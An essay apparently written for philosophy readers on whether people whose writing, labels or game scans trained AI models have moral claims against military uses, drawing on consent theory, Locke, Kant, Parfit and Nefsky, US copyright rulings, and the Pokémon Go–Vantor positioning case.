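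Pistilli and Trevelin raise two further problems. First, contributors cannot really withdraw, because making a model unlearn their data is very difficult at scale. France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still have the training data retrain periodically to honor deletion requests, where this is not disproportionate. Second, people who consent may lose control over their own future, for instance when a synthetic version of them speaks against their values, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the autonomy trap. But people can validly choose to do things they cannot reverse, such as publishing a memoir. Both problems are good reasons to warn contributors clearly and to ask them again for new kinds of use, but they would make consent invalid only if the developer had hidden them.

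In practice, many contributors get no such warning. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. A former Mechanical Turk labeler, whom they call Katie, stopped when she was asked to tag photographs of border crossings. She had not realized that her work "could be used for something that I personally didn't agree with." Whoever commissioned the tags presumably had a purpose and could have stated it in a sentence, so specific consent would have been easy to seek. Another worker, Fiona, was shown samples when she applied to moderate content, but the job turned out to consist of gruesome videos from the war in her home country. She did not realize that her decisions were training an AI system.

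Ajmani and colleagues use the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw from training if properly informed and given the choice. They contrast such people with Falen, a mental health expert who labels therapy sessions for an AI company. She knows what the model is for, and when a session is too distressing, she can ask for another. This is a modest form of continuing consent, and it seems to require little of the company.

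Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and the exceptions were employees who thought their company owned it. One software engineer was comfortable with training for now but expected to become more reluctant if the tools grew good enough to threaten his job. Another doubted that employees could refuse, since the company could do whatever it liked with their code. Threatening to dismiss workers who refuse comes close to coercion in Wertheimer's sense, though it matters whether they agreed to such uses when they took the job.

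Most of these complaints concern jobs, money and control, but a few are moral. When Kyi and colleagues asked about credit, a product designer said, "I would be pissed if someone used my work for political reasons," and gave images made by a far-right group as an example. Some participants did not want their names attached to a model, because they could not control what people did with it and wanted less responsibility for the results. So at least some creative workers worry about their own part in what others do with their work, as the biobank donors did. Neither study can show how common this worry is, because the samples were tiny and the researchers found people through their own contacts, activist mailing lists and a freelancing site.

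### Does publishing something permit every later use?

The novelist did not consent, so the developer can only point to the fact that she published. But publishing a work does not permit every use of it. A songwriter who releases a song has not allowed every company to print the words. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition tool, which police forces came to use widely. People who posted holiday pictures had let strangers look at them, but they could not have consented to a police database that nobody had described to them.

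The developer has a better argument, which people easily confuse with the one about permission. It concerns what authors are owed in the first place. An army officer may read the novelist's book about a siege, learn something about how besieged people behave, and use it in planning the next siege. She would be appalled, but she would have no claim against him, because authors have never had authority over what readers do with what they learn. If training a model is enough like reading, the developer didn't need her permission either, even if she had printed "not for military use" on every cover.

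Developers might also point out that many websites did not use the tools they had to keep crawlers out. The main one is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the programs that may not visit, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains behind three large public collections of training text, using monthly copies from a web archive from 2016 to April 2024.

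In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Blocking began to rise sharply just after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawlers for AI. Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for about 45% of the tokens in C4, one of the three collections.

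Many owners seem to have stayed silent because they did not know about the training or had not thought about it. Longpre and colleagues make no claim about whether that silence implied consent. The later refusals are poor evidence of moral objections, because news sites have obvious commercial reasons to keep AI companies out. The refusals were also inconsistent. Owners blocked OpenAI far more often than Meta, and 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic did not recognize but not the name of its real crawler.

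Even a perfect robots.txt file could not express the novelist's objection, because it can list who may visit but not for what purpose. Longpre and colleagues suggest a new standard that would let website owners permit some uses, such as search engines or noncommercial AI, and refuse others. But the owner would still decide. A volunteer moderator whom Ajmani and colleagues call Sabrina knows that AI companies train on the forum she looks after, and describes herself as "a reluctant participant." Her staying is no evidence that she approves, because her only way to stop the companies from using her work is to leave a community that means a lot to her.

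### What is left when consent is missing

Pistilli and Trevelin commend a view that Catherine Flick developed from work by Neil Manson and O'Neill, in which consent is best understood as a waiver of normative expectations. A person who consents releases others from something they would otherwise owe her. Valid consent, on this view, applies to everything that fits the description she agreed to. A contributor who knowingly agreed to military customers may still think and say that the army's use is wrong, but she cannot complain that the developer wronged her by selling to the army. Her consent does not make the sale right, and it waives only her own claims.

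People who consent to some uses of their data can still object to others. If a hospital collects scans for cancer research, and a developer that knows this trains a model on them to monitor office workers, the patients can point to the terms on which they gave the scans. Those terms may also bear on how the finished model is used. Hanley and colleagues propose that developers who combine brain data collected under different terms should follow the strictest terms for now. Under that rule, the terms of one small archive could govern a model built from millions of sources, so most developers would probably leave the archive out. Either choice would respect the patients' terms, but the novelist attached no terms to her books.

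A contributor whose consent was invalid or never sought keeps whatever claims she had before, but she does not gain any new ones. A man who paints his own front door purple without his neighbor's consent does not wrong her, because he never needed it. To show that missing consent matters, we first have to show that the developer needed consent, and for what.

The developer may have needed the novelist's consent to copy her books. If a cook steals a vegetarian's cookbook, learns to make sauces from it and opens a steakhouse, he owes her the price of the book, an apology and perhaps some of his profits, but the theft doesn't entitle her to decide what he serves. Similarly, a developer that copied the novels without asking might owe her money or have to leave them out of its next model, and this would be true even if it sold the model only to hospitals. She didn't consent to the model's helping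 a child with homework or to its planning an air strike, so the missing consent cannot explain why she should have a claim against one use and not the other.

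## Does supplying data give anyone a claim on the finished model?

Not having consented gives the novelist no claims beyond those she already had, so a claim on the army's use of the model would need another basis. There are at least five possibilities. She may own part of the model because her labor went into it. She may have an author's right to protect her work from abuse. The developer may have made her complicit in killing, used her merely as a means, or profited from something she helped to make on terms that are unfair to her.

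Any of these could be sound and still be of little use to her, because the claim might cover only the copying of her novels, which ended years ago. To stop the army, she needs a claim that also covers the sale of the finished model or the way the model behaves.

### Ownership and authorship

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that a person comes to own an unowned thing by working on it. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* applies this theory to creators whose works went into training sets. To give the novelist control over the model, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

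1. She owns herself, so she owns her labor.
2. A person who mixes her labor with an unowned thing comes to own it, at least where she leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
3. The novelist's labor went into the model, so she owns part of it.
4. An owner may decide how others use her property.

Locke's theory makes a novelist the owner of her novels, and an owner can object to copying. It is much harder to derive from this a claim on a model trained on them. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a man who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea, where it spreads evenly through the water, comes to own the sea or only loses his juice. The novelist did not even add her novels to the training data herself. If a stranger takes someone's juice and pours it into the sea, he owes the owner for the juice, but the owner has no more claim to the sea than before.

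Other people have also put work into the model. The Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude* uses the same passage of Locke to argue that AI tools will increasingly be a product of their users' labor, which would support treating a personalized AI as the user's property. By that reasoning, a soldier who spends a year adapting the model to his work may own more of it than the novelist does. She could reply that co-owners each have some say, as apartment owners do in a shared building. But co-owners often vote in proportion to their shares, and hers would be tiny. Ownership through labor therefore gives her control over copying and perhaps a small part of the proceeds from sales, but almost no control over how the model behaves.

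Many countries also recognize moral rights, which protect an author's personal tie to her work rather than her income from it. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to distortion or other derogatory treatment of their work that would harm their honor or reputation. The rationale is that a work expresses its author, so someone who degrades it injures her even if he paid for his copy. A composer might use this right to stop a political party she despises from playing her requiem at a rally. Because the right can protect an objection that has nothing to do with money, it looks promising for a pacifist.

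An army that plans its supplies with a model trained on a novelist's books does not print, perform or alter her novels. A soldier who reads the supply plan sees nothing of hers in it, and nobody will think less of her because of it. Kyi and colleagues point out that even the right to credit would be hard to pass down the chain of companies that build a model. People who compile databases have moral rights of their own, and some developers train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model produced. An author who complains of distortion has the same problem, because she must first show that her work is present.

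A novelist can sometimes show that a model's output draws on her work. If a recruiter asks the model to rewrite her siege novel so that the hero enlists, and it does, the result is recognizably her book but contradicts what she wrote it to say. An author's right to protect her work can cover that rewrite, but not a supply plan the model writes or the sale of the model to the army.

### Complicity and use

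The novelist would probably say that the developer has made her part of the killing. Her argument has three premises. People bear some responsibility for the wrongs they take part in, even when their part changes nothing. The developer makes her take part in a wrong by selling the army a model trained on her novels. Nobody may make another person take part in a wrong without a good reason.

Whether she takes part depends on what counts as taking part. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, explains Christopher Kutz's influential answer that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. For example, two friends go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Because they were picnicking together, the friend who fetched the drinks owes the gardener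 some response, such as an apology, even though that friend did nothing wrong.

The novelist wrote for her readers, years before the sale, and never intended to do her part in a war. A thief who uses a pacifist's car in a bank robbery wrongs her without making her a robber. On Kutz's account, the novelist is likewise not complicit, so she cannot argue that the developer made her complicit.

Labelers, by contrast, do intend to contribute to an AI system. Kutz adds that the participants' ideas of the project must overlap sufficiently. A labeler who thinks she is tagging roads for a tourist map, when the buyer wants to guide drones, is not taking part in the drone project. If she finds out and carries on, she probably is. The former labeler who stopped when she was asked to tag photographs of border crossings seems to have seen her position this way. Complicity therefore gives labelers a claim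 to know who will buy the model and to be free to stop, but it gives a labeler who knows the truth and has left no claim to change how the model behaves.

Another way to put the complaint is that the developer violated Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. We use each other as means all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to drive and earns a wage. The novelist made no such agreement, and the developer used her books for a purpose she abhors without considering whether she could accept it.

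A developer that trains a model on a novelist's books wants the choices she made about which word should follow which, and would have no use for books of random letters. The developer could answer that it used her books and not her, just as a camper who burns a novel to keep warm is not using the novelist, but the camper wants only the paper. Labelers have an even better reply to the developer, since the company pays them for their judgment.

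If this argument works, the developer wronged the novelist when it took her novels for its own ends, whatever those ends were. Selling to armies may make the wrong worse, especially if the developer planned the sale from the start or hid it from people it asked for help. The argument has trouble showing that the developer uses her again whenever the model answers a soldier. The supply plan the model writes is not her prose, so the case differs from that of a radio station, which uses a singer whenever it plays her record because the record is her own performance.

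### Fair terms for a joint product

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) connects training on creative work with an old worry about exploitation, that companies extract value from people who receive little or no compensation. A model that can imitate its sources makes the connection to the original workers more apparent. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues more bluntly that large AI companies exploit creators by training on copyrighted work and devalue their labor by failing to disclose, license or pay fairly.

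The argument behind these complaints is roughly that a model is the joint product of the company that trained it and the people who produced the data. Those who profit from a joint product owe the other contributors terms they could reasonably accept, and few people could reasonably accept giving their work for nothing.

Most people who argue that supplying data gives contributors a claim on the model are arguing about money. Perhaps a fair fee is all that the developer owes, since a grower who gets a fair price for her grapes has no say over who drinks the wine. But fairness depends partly on what people have at stake, and no fee would settle the pacifist's objection. Growers can also gain a say by forming a cooperative, where they may vote on what it makes and whom it supplies. If contributors had been able to bargain before training began, some would surely have asked for limits on use,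 and the developer might have accepted a few of those limits to get the data.

Terms can cover anything the parties care about, so this argument can apply to the model's sale and behavior as well as the copying. That makes it the most useful argument for the novelist, but it entitles her only to a fair way of settling the terms. She shares that claim with millions of other contributors, many of whom may be glad that the army has the model, so she could lose even if the process is fair.

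Kyi and colleagues suggest that groups might consent together, perhaps through bodies like the works councils that represent employees in some European countries. They also think that if someone consents but later refuses after the technology advances, her earlier consent should still stand, and the developer should not have to remove her work from systems it has already trained. That seems fair to developers, who could otherwise never rely on an agreement, but it does not apply to the novelist, who never made an agreement.

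### One part in 11.5 million

A developer may think that arithmetic disposes of all these arguments. Twelve novels of about 80,000 words each come to roughly 1.3 million tokens. If the developer trained the model on a corpus (a body of text) of 15 trillion tokens, the novelist supplied

1,300,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000087

of it, or about one part in 11.5 million. If a program read the corpus at a steady pace for a year, it would finish her life's work in under three seconds. Removing the novels would change almost nothing about the model, and about 115,000 equally prolific writers would have to leave before the corpus shrank by 1%.

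Tokens are only a rough measure of influence. The only surviving account of a siege might influence a model more than the thousandth retelling of a fairy tale, and engineers have methods for estimating such effects. Labelers can contribute far larger shares of the data in a later stage of training. For example, someone who wrote 500 of 50,000 sample answers supplied 1% of them. But nearly everyone whose work the developer scraped contributed a tiny share by any measure. The developer may conclude that honoring the novelist's objection would achieve nothing, and that she contributed too little to have a complaint.

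Derek Parfit warned against quick conclusions of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he described several "mistakes in moral mathematics." One is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four people would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person would be right to join even if that meant leaving someone else to die. Other mistakes are to ignore very small chances or very small effects on very many people, and to look at each act alone when many acts together cause the harm.

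Parfit illustrated the last of these with a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single notch, but by the end he is in agony. It would be absurd if none of the torturers had done anything wrong. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. As Nefsky observes, a torturer can still ask why his turn belongs to the set if the pain would have been just as bad without it.

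In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends the simpler answer that people in such cases are wrong to think their acts cannot matter. A butcher might order chickens in crates of 25, so that most purchases have no effect on the next order. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for another 25 chickens. The expected result of buying one chicken is therefore that one more is raised and killed.

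A model could have a threshold too. The army might buy it only if it passes a test that it would have failed with slightly less training text. Let *B* be the total harm that the model does, *g* the total good, and *n* the number of equal contributions. If each contribution has a 1/*n* chance of deciding whether the model passes, its expected harm is *B*/*n* and its expected good is *g*/*n*. Dividing both totals by 11.5 million doesn't change which is larger, so the size of her share can't decide whether she should want her novels included. If the army's use caused 1,000 wrongful deaths and did no good, the expected harm from her novels would equal about a 1 in 11,500 chance of one death. If the model did more good than harm overall, the same reasoning would favor leaving her novels in.

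In practice, the chance of tipping the balance is probably much lower than 1 in 11.5 million. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Mark Budolfson's observation that buffers in a supply chain can make us confident that we are far from any threshold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan's use of expected consequences. A developer has enormous buffers, since it throws away much of the data it collects and could instantly replace 1.3 million tokens. Kagan accepts that such knowledge can matter. If a reliable informant tells a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, the shopper knows that a 67th purchase will not trigger an order, and Kagan's argument no longer shows that buying the chicken is wrong.

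Philosophers also disagree about cases like the torturers', which seem to have no threshold. Kagan argues that they must have at least one. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end, so at some setting his answer changes, and that notch has made a difference. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) similarly holds that either many contributions each make a small difference or a few trigger large ones. Nefsky accepts that some acts matter more than they seem to, but says we can't rule out cases in which a single act makes no difference. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable. Either way, the developer is right that removing one writer's novels would do next to nothing for the people the army attacks.

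The novelist may still have a complaint. If she complains of being made complicit, then on Kutz's account the complaint fails because she lacked the relevant intention, not because her share of the data is tiny. Someone with that intention can take part without making any difference, and someone without it does not take part, however much of her work others use. A writer who unknowingly supplied half the corpus would be no more complicit than the novelist.

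Nefsky thinks a small enough share can matter, though, because it can prevent an act from counting as participation. A torturer who receives fifty dollars for turning the dial, and who knows that his notch will not change the pain, may intend only to earn the money. One could reply that an act can count as participation because it expresses support. Nefsky tests this reply on another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, and no single pint makes a difference that the men can feel. If adding a pint matters only as an expression of support, she argues, wearing a T-shirt in support of the project would serve equally well. By the same reasoning, a contributor who wants her work removed only as a protest could protest just as well in a letter to a newspaper. Removal is worth more than a letter only if she has an interest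 in keeping her own work out of the project, as many biobank donors seem to have. That interest need not shrink as the corpus grows, just as a vegetarian's objection to beef stock in her soup does not depend on how much of a cow went into it.

The argument from Kant faces a similar challenge. Nefsky writes that a torturer who turns the dial up one notch, when that notch changes nothing, does not seem to be treating the victim in any way, so it is hard to see how he treats the victim merely as a means. A developer could likewise say that it never used the novelist, because the model would have been the same without her. But the developer copied her books in order to train on them. A captain who tricks a hundred men into rowing his ship, when 99 would have been enough, cannot tell each man that he wasn't used.

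The captain example also shows why the developer's arithmetic is misleading. Parfit's torturers each did one tiny thing, whereas the developer did one enormous thing to millions of people. A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of ten million accounts has stolen $100,000, even though no depositor will miss the money. *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020) makes the related point that when someone cannot stop a group from doing harm, the fault lies with those who do it. The novelist's inability to change the model may excuse her, but it doesn't excuse the developer.

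Nefsky imagines a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old and joins some stronger people in pushing a car uphill. His effort does not move the car any faster or make the work any easier for the others, so it is odd to call it his fair share. But if thousands of people like Small push a car together, Nefsky agrees that each is doing his share, even though the car would move just as well if any one of them stopped. She thinks the solution is to explain how an act can help without making a difference. Most of a web corpus comes from people like Small. A developer can truthfully tell almost any of them that it did not need that person's work, even though it could not have built the model without their combined work.

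Dilution therefore weakens an individual's demand for control the most. It weakens a demand that contributors make together much less, which is another reason the argument from fair terms is stronger than the others. Each depositor has a good claim to a cent, and together they have a claim to $100,000, but no depositor gets to decide what the clerk buys with the money.

### Teachers, readers and models

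People who deny that contributors have any claim on a model often think of cases like the officer who learns from the novelist's book about a siege, or a chemistry teacher whose gifted pupil later designs weapons. Over three years, the teacher may supply a tenth of what the pupil knows about chemistry. The teacher may feel betrayed by the weapons work but has no right to forbid it. A tenth is far more than the novelist's one part in 11.5 million, and it still does not give the teacher a claim.

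Teachers have no such authority partly because a veto would let them govern their pupils' lives. The developer cannot use this argument, because the novelist wants to restrict a company's sales, not a person's career. But teachers also lack authority because nobody owns the facts of chemistry once others have learned them. This second reason applies to models as well, since the novelist does not own English grammar or the fact that besieged cities run out of salt.

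A model still differs from a reader in the scale of its use, the copying involved and its commercial ownership, and these differences might matter. Suppose a military academy buys a novelist's siege novel for every cadet for fifty years, and thousands of officers learn from it. The consequences could be much graver than those of one officer's reading, so everybody, not only the novelist, would have more reason to care about them. But the larger scale would still give her no authority over what the officers did.

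Training does differ from a cadet reading a library book, because a developer has to copy the text to train on it. US courts have not settled when developers may do this (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use, the legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, 2025, *Judge Alsup*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that this ruling and another that month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, depended on the evidence in each case. In the combined suits against OpenAI in New York, the defendants have asked for a ruling on fair use, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group of rights holders, has filed a brief against them.

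On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it found for the copyright owner. It held that ROSS Intelligence had unfairly copied headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database, to train a competing search tool. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The tool did not generate text, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning soon.

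ROSS made a kind of dilution argument, that it had taken less than a tenth of 1% of Westlaw's headnotes. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court rejected this argument, partly because each headnote was a complete work. The court also considered why ROSS wanted the copies, and the company's hope of replacing Westlaw counted against it. A supply plan does not replace a novel, so the use the pacifist hates most may be one of the easiest for a developer to defend in a copyright case. These rulings all concern whether a developer may copy. Even if authors won every case, a developer that bought a license could still sell the model to an army unless the license prohibited it.

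Some people propose a new right that would go further. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) describes a "learning right," which would let an author allow people to view a work but forbid them to use it in making new work, including by training AI. The essay opposes the idea, with good reason, because such a right would also cover a young writer who learned to build a plot from the novelist's books. A right against machine training alone would avoid that problem, but it would still cover only what goes into a model. The novelist could sell that right, and a developer that bought it would owe her nothing further when the army asked to use the model.

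Unlike a pupil's knowledge, a model is under the commercial control of a developer, which builds it from the writing of millions of people, charges for access and decides who may use it. This strengthens the case for fair terms, because the developer is profiting from something that others helped to make. Its control may also have a weaker legal basis than it appears to. AI companies routinely set conditions on how customers may use their models and the output, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that they probably own no intellectual property rights in either.

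The novelist might ask why a company can restrict the later use of things it does not own when she cannot do the same for books she owns. The usual answer is that customers accept the company's terms when they sign up, while nobody who read or scraped her novels accepted any terms from her. A labeler with a contract, or a hospital that holds its patients' scans, could insist on such terms before handing anything over, but the novelist would need other writers to insist with her.

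## What follows from objections to military use?

Unlike the novelist, Pokémon Go players dealt with a company that asked for their data and set out terms. In June 2026, newspapers reported that videos recorded for the game had helped train an AI model, and that a defense contractor was preparing to put the resulting technology into drones and other military robots. At least one player objected on moral grounds. The companies replied that the contractor had never received the videos.

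### From a game to a defense contract

Pokémon Go, which the US company Niantic released in 2016, shows cartoon creatures on a phone's screen as if they were standing in the street. From 2021, Niantic gave players in-game rewards for filming the statues, buildings and parks that served as stops in the game. Filming was optional, and Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), which drew on Dutch newspaper reports. Players who agreed gave Niantic a license that it could pass on to other companies. PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems* quotes terms that also made the license worldwide, royalty-free and perpetual.

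In November 2024 Niantic announced a Large Geospatial Model. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) described a system that would learn to understand a scene and connect it to millions of others. According to an editor's note, players' scans helped build the model, but ordinary play did not.

The project grew out of Niantic's visual positioning system, which works out where a camera is from its images. The system finds six numbers, three for the camera's location and three for the way it is turned. Roughly, it picks out recognizable features, such as the corner of a plinth, and searches for the numbers that would put those features where they appear in the image. Because the system needs no satellite signal, it can help a delivery robot between tall buildings, or a drone when an enemy is jamming GPS.

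In 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, for $3.5 billion. The mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, which kept the earlier scans. That December it announced a partnership with Vantor, a US defense and intelligence contractor formerly called Maxar Intelligence. Vantor (2025) explained that Niantic Spatial's system would locate cameras on the ground while Vantor's software located aircraft, so that a drone and a person below could share coordinates without GPS. According to The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones*, Niantic Spatial reported that in early tests errors fell by up to 70% and accuracy reached about 1.5 meters.

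The Dutch newspaper Trouw traced the connection to the game in early June 2026. On June 8, Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that its positioning system was "award-ready" on a marketplace for US Army buyers.

News reports differ on how much the players supplied. DroneXL and several others give a figure of about 30 billion scans, which can't be right. In late 2024 Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week, according to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue,’* and at that rate 30 billion would have taken more than 570 years. The figure almost certainly refers to images, since each scan contained hundreds of them. At its launch, Niantic Spatial described a model built on "over 30 billion posed images," meaning images with a known camera position and direction. The company now says they came from both ground and overhead sensors, so players did not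 take all of them. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, puts the number of scans in the hundreds of millions. A keen player who made 100 scans of 300 images each would have supplied about a millionth of the images.

### Why the denial misses the objection

Floris De Hingh, a Dutch Pokémon Go player who started in 2016, told Trouw that the news was tragic. "First you think you are playing a game," he said, "and then suddenly your data can be used in a war." NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026) reports that he was very opposed to the US war against Iran.

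Vantor told Trouw that it would not use *Pokémon Go* data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that sharing the data was not part of the agreement, and that its models were a product of training and did not give anyone access to the scans. *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026) reports that both companies repeated that Vantor did not receive the scans, but confirmed that Niantic used them to train its models.

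These statements may all be true, and they largely answer a complaint about privacy. De Hingh had filmed the inside of his apartment and might be relieved that no contractor can watch the video, but he objected to helping in a war. Suppose a pacifist volunteers to train a rescue dog, and the charity later sells the dog to an army for tracking enemy soldiers. She would not be comforted to learn that the army never saw her training notes. For someone with De Hingh's objection, the most important fact is that the scans trained the company's models, which Niantic Spatial confirmed.

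The companies could more usefully argue that the scans are only weakly connected to Vantor's system. Niantic Spatial has said that players' scans trained an "early version" of its model, and that the model increasingly learns from data its business customers generate. Neither company has said whether engineers built the later versions on the early one, which would have carried over the players' influence, or started again without the scans, which would have removed most of it. Vantor told PC Gamer that it was only "exploring adapting" the ground system, and that its own positioning relies on satellite imagery. Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026) found no direct link between Vantor's work and the scans.

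Nobody has shown that a military drone has flown with the help of Pokémon Go players' scans, but there is good evidence that Vantor and Niantic Spatial intend their joint system for military use. In Vantor's announcement, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, Brian McClendon, says the Large Geospatial Model would let the system work when GPS is unavailable, and Niantic Spatial describes the partnership as serving "military and industrial operations." Jeroen van den Hoven, who teaches the ethics of technology at TU Delft, told Trouw that the system could not have progressed so quickly without the scans. He thought the players had contributed to military applications "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively."

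The players did agree to broad terms. Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL replies that agreeing to play a game doesn't amount to consenting to a weapons program, even if the weapons turn out to be defensible. That objection would be too strong if Niantic had told players plainly that armies might become customers. Van den Hoven thinks the players were misled, and whether he is right depends partly on what Niantic expected when it asked them to agree.

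At a public event on November 14, 2024, a former British Army officer asked McClendon, then a Niantic executive, whether he could imagine armies buying the new model. McClendon said he "could definitely see it." He thought this would be fine if an army wanted the same thing as a consumer, but that "adding amplitude to war" would be an issue. Niantic was still collecting scans at the time. There is no evidence that it had military customers in mind in 2021, so people who scanned early have a weaker complaint about concealment than people who scanned after the event. Niantic could have warned the later group by adding one sentence to the screen where they accepted its terms. They have a good case that it should have done so, but that complaint is about how Niantic collected the scans and gives them no say over whom it sells to now.

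### Photographs, labels and songs

People were unknowingly supplying data for military AI well before Pokémon Go players did. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Stanford researchers had built a dataset called Brainwash from the webcam of a San Francisco café, and that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had used it. The café's customers had not agreed to either use. Stanford took the dataset down but could not recover the copies others had already made.

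The same year, The Intercept reported on workers who had labeled images for Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google was working on the program. The workers found the tasks on a crowdsourcing site that did not tell them what the labels were for. Their complaint was stronger than that of the café's customers in one respect, because whoever ordered the labels knew the purpose while dealing with the workers. A worker who learned the purpose could have turned down the next task, as the labeler asked to tag photographs of border crossings did.

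*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that debates about dangerous AI have concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the surveillance and targeting for which armies already use AI. Commercial models contain personal information, and nobody can reliably prevent people from using it to find targets. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to insulate both military systems and personal data from commercial models.

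The pacifist novelist would welcome such a separation, but the argument for it rests on the danger to civilians and to the security of the military systems, not on her objection.

In 2025 several bands, including Deerhoof and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, took their music off Spotify because its founder, Daniel Ek, had led an investment in Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI software. They objected to earning money for a company whose founder was putting his wealth into weapons, and did not accuse Helsing of training on their songs. Leaving ended their own part in it, but Ek kept his investment. It would be hard to argue that he wronged them by keeping it, since they had no authority over his money.

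A Pokémon Go player who deletes the game does not withdraw the scans he has already contributed, because Niantic has trained on them. He needs the developer to act, for example by leaving his scans out of the next model.

### The reasons developers give

Objections from people who helped make a technology have changed a developer's military policy at least once. After thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. But Google needed these employees, and they could resign, so it may have responded more to their power than to any obligation to them. The data labelers had no comparable influence. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, when two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national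 security.

The largest dispute of early 2026 was between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current models are not reliable enough to power weapons without human oversight. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and announced similar limits.

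Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do what the department asked, but he meant the company's conscience. He did not argue that the writers whose work trained Claude would object, and Anthropic had no reason to think they would all agree with its policy. Anthropic was willing to do much other military work, including intelligence analysis and planning, which the pacifist novelist would also refuse to support. Its two exceptions protect people whom a government might watch or kill by mistake, so they would be justified even if no contributor had complained.

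Niantic Spatial now lists defense as one of its three main markets. In its *Responsible Innovation Policy*, the company welcomes defense customers because its technology can "protect people and democracies," and promises to work with all customers to uphold human rights. The policy does not name any military use that the company would refuse. When reporters asked about the players, the company pointed out that they had submitted their scans voluntarily. It treated this as permission and did not discuss whether the players' opinion of military use might matter.

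McClendon's earlier distinction between ordinary uses and those that add to war would not have restricted the company much either. Delivery robots and drones carrying bombs both need positioning, so if an army's use is acceptable whenever it needs the same function as a consumer, almost any sale of a positioning system is acceptable. The players who object are concerned about what the army will use the positioning for.

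### Refusing to fight and refusing to pay

Many countries excuse people from fighting if they sincerely believe that killing is wrong. It seems inconsistent to respect a pacifist's conscience when the army drafts her but not when a developer wants her work to train a model that the army will use. If the comparison holds, it could explain why a moral objection binds someone who does not share it, which ownership, complicity and the other arguments did not.

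US draft law exempts people whose moral or religious beliefs forbid them to take part in war in any form. The novelist would qualify, but De Hingh might not if he objects only to some wars. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not cover people who object only to a particular war, partly because officials would struggle to judge such objections fairly. A mapping company has less reason to make this distinction. It does not need to test De Hingh's sincerity before leaving out his videos, because nobody else has to go to war in his place.

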